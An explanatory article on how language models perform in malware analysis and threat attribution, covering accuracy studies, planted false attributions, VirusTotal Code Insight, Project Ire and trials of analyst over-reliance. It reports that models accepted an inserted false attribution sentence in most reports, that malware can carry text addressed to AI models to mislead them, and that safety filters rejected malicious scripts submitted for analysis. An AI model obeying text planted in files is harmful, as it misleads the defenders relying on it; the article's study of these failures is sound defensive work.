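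They also ran each model ten times on the same input and concluded that the answers were inconsistent. The inconsistency was small for reading reports, where the range for average precision or recall was never wider than 0.02. But individual answers can change even when the average doesn't, since a model could get different reports wrong on each run.

Qian repeated the extraction task in October 2026 with the newer models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and, for part of the study, the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol. The two cheaper models found at least 95% of the responsible groups in the test reports, but only 28% to 34% of the groups they listed were in the answer key. These figures are not comparable with the 87–89% from 2025, because Qian counted every additional group in a model's list as an error.

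Most of the extra answers were real names from the report. Qian had other language models examine 360 extracted groups, vulnerabilities and techniques. After weighting the results to represent the full set, Qian estimated that 66% were only background mentions, such as a group that had used a similar tool years before. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the answer key, and about 1% had no support in the text. Picking the wrong name out of a report is a different error from inventing domains, as models did in the Emotet test, but either can lead to a false accusation.

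The models' stated confidence was nearly useless for judging how likely an answer was to be correct. It averaged above 80%, while only 5% to 32% of the answers were correct under this strict scoring. GPT-6.1-Sol, the more expensive model, was also poorly calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.63 and 0.94.

Asking the same question five times and counting how often a name recurred worked better. For DeepSeek's group names, precision was 50% among the most consistent 30% of answers, compared with 32% overall. But a model can repeat the same misreading every time, and in one ranking by consistency, 11 of the first 13 group names were wrong.

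### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose a model drafts a report on the wholesaler's malware and writes that it "may be linked" to a group called Walnut. An editor shortens this to "linked to Walnut". Someone copies the claim into a shared database, and a second company cites the database in its own report. When an analyst later asks another model about the malware, a web search finds three pages that name Walnut, all of which go back to the first draft.

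The example is invented, but studies have tested or described several of the steps. Qian inserted one sentence into each of 45 threat reports, falsely attributing the attack to a different organisation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 96%. In a sense, the models did what Qian had asked, because the task was to extract what the report stated. A careful reader would still have noticed that the report now contained two conflicting attributions. A related test inserted a sentence that mentioned a vulnerability but explicitly described it as unrelated to the case, and DeepSeek still connected it to the attack in 27% of reports. Confidence scores were about as high for the false items as for the true ones.

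Merging names in a database can make the error larger. Saha and colleagues treated two groups as the same if they shared a single name or alias, a reasonable way to combine large collections. But if someone had wrongly listed "Walnut" as an alias of another group, this method would have merged both groups' tools and techniques into one profile. Later intrusions by either group would then seem to match that profile, making the mistake look better supported.

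The number of pages that repeat an attribution can be misleading, because reports are separate evidence only if their authors reached the conclusion independently. If two of three reports copied the third, they add almost nothing. A model that summarises search results may not be able to tell copied reports from independent ones unless the pages name their sources, so a database should keep the original source, its date and its wording, including any hedge such as "may".

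GPT-4 confused APT41 with APT29 in a test, where nobody acted on the answer, and Qian planted the false sentences deliberately. So far, these studies point to a risk, but neither shows how often a model's false attribution has reached a published report or led a company or government to blame the wrong people. Human analysts drew the mistaken conclusions about Olympic Destroyer in 2018, so that case is not evidence about language models, though it does show that false attributions can spread without them.

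### Confidence levels and competing explanations

Intelligence analysts usually rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. The rating depends on the quality of the evidence, how many independent sources support the judgement and how well the evidence rules out other explanations. Analysts can rate each claim separately. Cisco Talos, for example, had only moderate confidence that Olympic Destroyer was the malware used at the Games, before it considered who had written it.

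Analysts also compare several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a formal version called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and concentrates on the evidence that fits some explanations better than others. Applied to three explanations for Olympic Destroyer, it might look like this:

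| Evidence | Lazarus did it | Somebody imitated Lazarus | Somebody reused published ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar type of file name | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The same method of erasing large files | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A Rich header from Lazarus that does not match the code | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |
| Motives and methods unlike those of Lazarus | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |

The first two rows don't help distinguish between the explanations, though they look like evidence against Lazarus when nobody has listed the alternatives. The evidence in the last two, which Kaspersky obtained by visiting the site and checking the file by hand, is much more useful.

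A language model can help fill in such a table, particularly by suggesting explanations the analyst has not considered. The analyst should ask it for the evidence against each candidate and let it answer "unknown". The report should not use the model's own confidence score as its confidence level, because those scores have matched the results poorly.

A short list of suspects can also be more useful than one name. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024), which attributes attacks from their techniques, recommends naming the two most likely groups and letting the analyst use other evidence to choose between them. *AURA* (2025), a system of cooperating language-model agents, also reports results for its two best candidates. It counts an attribution as correct if the right answer appears in any of three attempts. This is a fair way to study a model's range, but it overstates how reliable the system would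 be in an investigation, where nobody knows which attempt is right.

The wholesaler's incident report can treat the malware family, the group and the sponsor separately. If the second file's code closely matches earlier samples, the analyst can name its family with high confidence. If criminals sell that malware to anyone who pays, the entries for the group and the sponsor should read "unknown". The analyst can add what evidence would change this, such as the attackers' use of the same private server against another company.

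## What happens when analysts rely on these tools at work?

Analysts usually work faster with a language model, and in controlled trials they also answered more questions correctly. They do worse when the model wrongly labels a threat harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with malicious emails that a Microsoft tool appeared to have judged harmless. Analysts who could see the tool's verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working alone missed 17%. Bono works for Microsoft, and most of the other figures on these tools also come from companies that sell them.

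Analysts often ask language models for help with commands. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, such as what a command line does, and 22% concerned writing or editing text. The average was low, at about seven queries per analyst per month, and only some of the analysts kept using the model.

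### A second opinion from VirusTotal

Google's VirusTotal service introduced Code Insight, which uses a language model to describe what a file's code does, in April 2023. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that the tool began with PowerShell scripts under 25 KB and now also reads Office documents with macros.

Two outside engines also analyze Office macros. VirusTotal (2023) announced the first, from the Spanish company Hispasec, using the example of an Excel file whose macros hid their text by encoding and splitting it. The engine labelled the file malicious and explained that the macros fetched a script that would give an attacker remote control. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += ByteDefend* (2024) announced the second and showed a Word document on which the two engines gave different verdicts. VirusTotal leaves the final decision to analysts and says they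 have all the necessary information because both engines explain how the macros work.

That is too optimistic. VirusTotal's *VT Code Insight* (2023) had warned a year earlier that a model given only the code may misjudge its intent. An analyst with two good explanations of the wholesaler's macro would still need the email, the sender and the process tree.

Code Insight and the antivirus products rarely disagree about Office files. SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024) reports a talk by Google's Vicente Diaz on more than 650,000 samples, in which the verdicts differed for less than 2% of Office files, less than 4% of PowerShell files and more than 25% of files in PHP, a language common on web servers. The PHP gap came from obfuscated code, which Code Insight flagged far more often. Agreement on a verdict does not show that the explanation is right. Diaz said his team had not checked every summary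 by hand but found the output consistent for the same code. But a model can repeat the same misreading consistently, as Qian found with group names.

VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) describes two files on which Code Insight and antivirus engines disagreed. Three of 63 engines had flagged the first, an old Flash game. Code Insight found no malicious behaviour and identified the game's encryption and scrambled code, which also occur in malware, as common protections against tampering. No engine had flagged the second, an image file, but Code Insight described a fake Colombian court website hidden inside it. VirusTotal's staff confirmed this by opening the file in a controlled environment. They found 44 similar files by searching other Code Insight reports, and 523 matches from the previous year by searching for a comment that the attackers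 had left in the code.

On 18 October 2025, Quintero and colleagues ran Code Insight on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time that day. This was a better test than selected examples, which cannot show how often the tool is right. Code Insight flagged 164 of the programs, while the antivirus products flagged 67. Manual review found that 30 of the antivirus detections were false alarms by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft later corrected, and that three more were programs one engine flags by policy.

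If Code Insight cleared all 33 of those files, the two methods agreed on at most 34, and Code Insight alone flagged at least 130. Quintero and colleagues put that last figure at "nearly 100", which is close to the difference between the two methods' totals. They confirmed several of the files that only Code Insight flagged as malware, including one that 11 engines had flagged ten days later, but many others were adware, game cheats or tools for pirating software. Code Insight also flagged a harmless component of Hopper, a program for reading compiled code, after describing its behaviour accurately. Without a count of such errors, nobody can calculate the tool's precision.

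### Project Ire and the files it does not flag

Microsoft's Project Ire, a prototype announced in 2025, classifies compiled programs rather than macros, so it would be more useful for the wholesaler's second file. In *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, Microsoft describes how conventional tools first identify the file type and map the order in which its code can run. A language model then examines one function after another with decompilers and other tools, and logs each finding. Another tool checks the claims in the final report against this log and against statements from human experts. In one case, this check marked a claim about a function as unsupported, and the claim was wrong.

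On Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. The malicious drivers came from a public list and the harmless ones from Windows Update, so the two groups may have been easy to tell apart. Microsoft's harder test used nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify. Precision was 0.89, recall was 0.26, and the false positive rate was 4%. For 4,000 files, those rates imply roughly these counts:

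| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious files | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
| Harmless files | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |

An analyst could reasonably act on most of the 650 alarms. But about half of the files that Project Ire did not flag were malicious, so for files this difficult, an analyst can infer almost nothing from the absence of an alarm.

Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that the system had been right in several cases where it contradicted human experts. These cases are encouraging, but they would have to be compared with the disagreements in which the expert was right.

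### Time saved and questions answered

Controlled trials show what a tool adds to an analyst's own work, but two studies from 2024 provide only limited evidence of this. Oniagbi's thesis tested language-model agents on first-line alert triage in a simulated environment. According to a summary by Deason and colleagues, the agents sped up triage and reduced mental effort but worked better as assistants than alone. Sophos tested models without analysts on turning questions into log searches, summarising incidents and rating their severity.

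*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial closest to malware analysis. A random half of the participants had Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant built into the company's security software. Everyone investigated the same simulated attacks, and one task was to answer questions about the scripts an attacker had used. The scores below are out of 5.

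| Script analysis | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 147 security professionals | 3.54 | 3.97 | 10% |
| 149 novices | 2.87 | 3.84 | 22% |

The professionals' 10% time saving was not statistically significant. Edelman and colleagues calculated it by using the group without Copilot to estimate how much longer a more accurate answer takes, then comparing the Copilot group's time with that longer time. This assumes that the unaided participants could have reached the same accuracy by working longer. Without this adjustment, the professionals' time saving was 14%.

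Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot does, while an analyst at work first has to decide what needs investigating. The professionals also didn't have their usual tools, which may have exaggerated Copilot's advantage.

Copilot's effect on written reports is harder to judge. Professionals who used it included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts in their incident summaries, compared with 4.67 without it. However, participants could paste in Copilot's summary, and the language model that counted the facts wasn't instructed to look for unsupported claims, so a summary could contain an invented domain without losing points for content.

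Users are also poor judges of how much time they save. The novices estimated that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Some of that group gave up early, so the actual saving may be more than five minutes. Still, a company that asks its analysts whether a tool saves time could get a misleading answer.

Results from working teams are consistent with these findings but are weaker evidence. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with others that had not in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. They found that three months after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident had fallen by 30% relative to the comparison group. They caution that other differences between the organisations could explain the fall. For example, a company might buy Copilot and hire more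 analysts in the same quarter.

Another company, Dropzone AI (2025), sells an AI analyst and worked with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to test it on 148 participants. Participants with the tool finished two investigations 45% and 61% faster and were more accurate, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Dropzone AI calls the study independent, although the company was a partner in it.

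### Planted mistakes in a queue of emails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A trial can measure both kinds of error only if the tool makes mistakes, and participants in most trials see too few of them.

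Bono asked 167 professional analysts to each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, another saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that software had sorted them. The agent had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono planted errors by changing some of its verdicts and giving them plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

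| | Saw the agent's verdicts | Worked alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught malicious emails that the agent had flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Cleared harmless emails that the agent had cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Flagged the harmless email that the agent had wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Missed the malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw the verdicts were not noticeably more likely to accept a false alarm, but they more often missed the planted malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. About 26 of 56 missed it, compared with about nine of the 52 who worked alone. The order of the emails may explain part of this difference, because the wrongly cleared email always came after the five that the agent had flagged. The third group could help separate the two effects, but Bono leaves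 it out of the main comparison.

Whether this counts as bias depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. Bono told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, and this was true of their queue. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Relying on the agent gained them about four points on the 19 correctly cleared emails and lost them about 1.2 on the planted one. Trusting the agent was sensible under those rules, but it could be a serious error in a real company, where one missed email can lead to a ransomware attack.

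Bono draws a different conclusion from the table. Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. He argues that little is lost because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. But 54% of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught the malicious email, which they would have missed if the product had closed it.

Closing emails automatically also accounts for most of the time saved. Bono calculates that analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent if it makes no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under his most pessimistic assumptions. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from not having to review the emails the agent clears. When analysts reviewed every email, they spent 11% less time with the agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

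If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch about 70%, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. After Bono adjusted for experience, the difference was four percentage points and not statistically significant, and he concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss of four points.

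No comparable trial appears to exist for explanations of macros or logs, but security staff do expect over-reliance there. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). As they delegated more to language models, the practitioners worried less about false alarms and more about attacks they would miss by relying on the models too much. The interviewers had put over-reliance on a list of risks to discuss, which may have made the concern seem more common than it is.

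Explanations from the AI do not necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which they reduced over-reliance because checking the answer was much easier than solving the task alone. For the wholesaler's macro, an analyst can check a domain in seconds with a decoder, but checking that the second file is harmless could take days. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it loses some of the time the AI saves.

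### Refusals, privacy and cost

Safety filters can stop a model from analyzing malware. GPT-4o's filter rejected many of the malicious scripts in the JavaScript test by Chen and colleagues. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. An analyst might then get an answer from a less capable model than the one the company bought because of its test scores.

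OpenAI verifies some customers' accounts, and Kassianik and colleagues measured lower scores after it verified theirs. A company should therefore test these tools on its own cases, with the level of access it has.

Files and logs can also contain confidential information. VirusTotal indexes the explanations its AI engines write, and subscribers can search them. In one example, an analyst searches for an internal network address and finds a Word document whose explanation mentions it. If the wholesaler's document named a customer or a server, another subscriber might find that the same way. Before uploading the document, an analyst could look up its hash to check whether VirusTotal already has it, which wouldn't reveal the contents. Google Cloud's *Automated malware triage and analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* describes private scanning, with a quota for each customer. A model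 on the company's own hardware avoids the outside service, but the two local models did worse than the cloud models in the Emotet test.

Published figures on cost per case are scarce. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day, so even one cent per file would come to $20,000 a day. Quintero and colleagues found complete decompiled programs too slow and expensive to process at that scale, so their software extracts the most informative parts, such as text and selected functions, and sends them to the model in a single request. This makes summaries affordable, but the model never receives the rest of the program.

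The cost of an investigation includes both the model and the analyst's time. If a model costs $3 per million input tokens, reading a 128,000-token sandbox report would cost about 38 cents, and an agent that reread it 20 times would cost nearly $8. Having an analyst who earns $60 an hour spend 15 minutes checking the answer would add $15. At these invented but plausible prices, a cheaper model saves little if its answers take longer to check.

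Some samples contain text addressed to AI models, which can mislead them about the file. VirusTotal saw people testing this within days of announcing Code Insight, but by May 2023 it had found no such malware in real attacks.

### Which decisions stay with a person?

Companies and researchers differ on which decisions need human review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA, an agent that investigates alerts and has a separate model context review its conclusion. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks in a test where an earlier approach had missed 40.4%. The paper still recommends human review for high-impact decisions.

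| Tool or group | Work for software | Decisions for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phishing agent | Closing emails it judges harmless | Whether a flagged email is malicious |
| Project Ire | Classifying programs and recording the evidence | Reviewing the evidence, though a strong case can justify automatic blocking |
| VirusTotal's macro engines | Explaining macros and suggesting a verdict | The final verdict |
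| AIDA | Gathering evidence and assessing alerts | High-impact decisions |
| Most practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues | Reports and summaries of threat intelligence | Detection and incident analysis |

People also improve the reports that software drafts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read.

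This work is becoming more automated. In April 2026, VirusTotal (2026) described experiments that let AI agents use Code Insight in their own decisions, instead of treating it as "something a human checks afterwards". If an agent wrongly closed the wholesaler's case, the second file would keep running, and no analyst would have a reason to look for it.

A company can estimate how often this happens by having analysts review a random sample of closed cases without seeing the software's verdict. If 1% of the closed cases were real attacks, a sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time.
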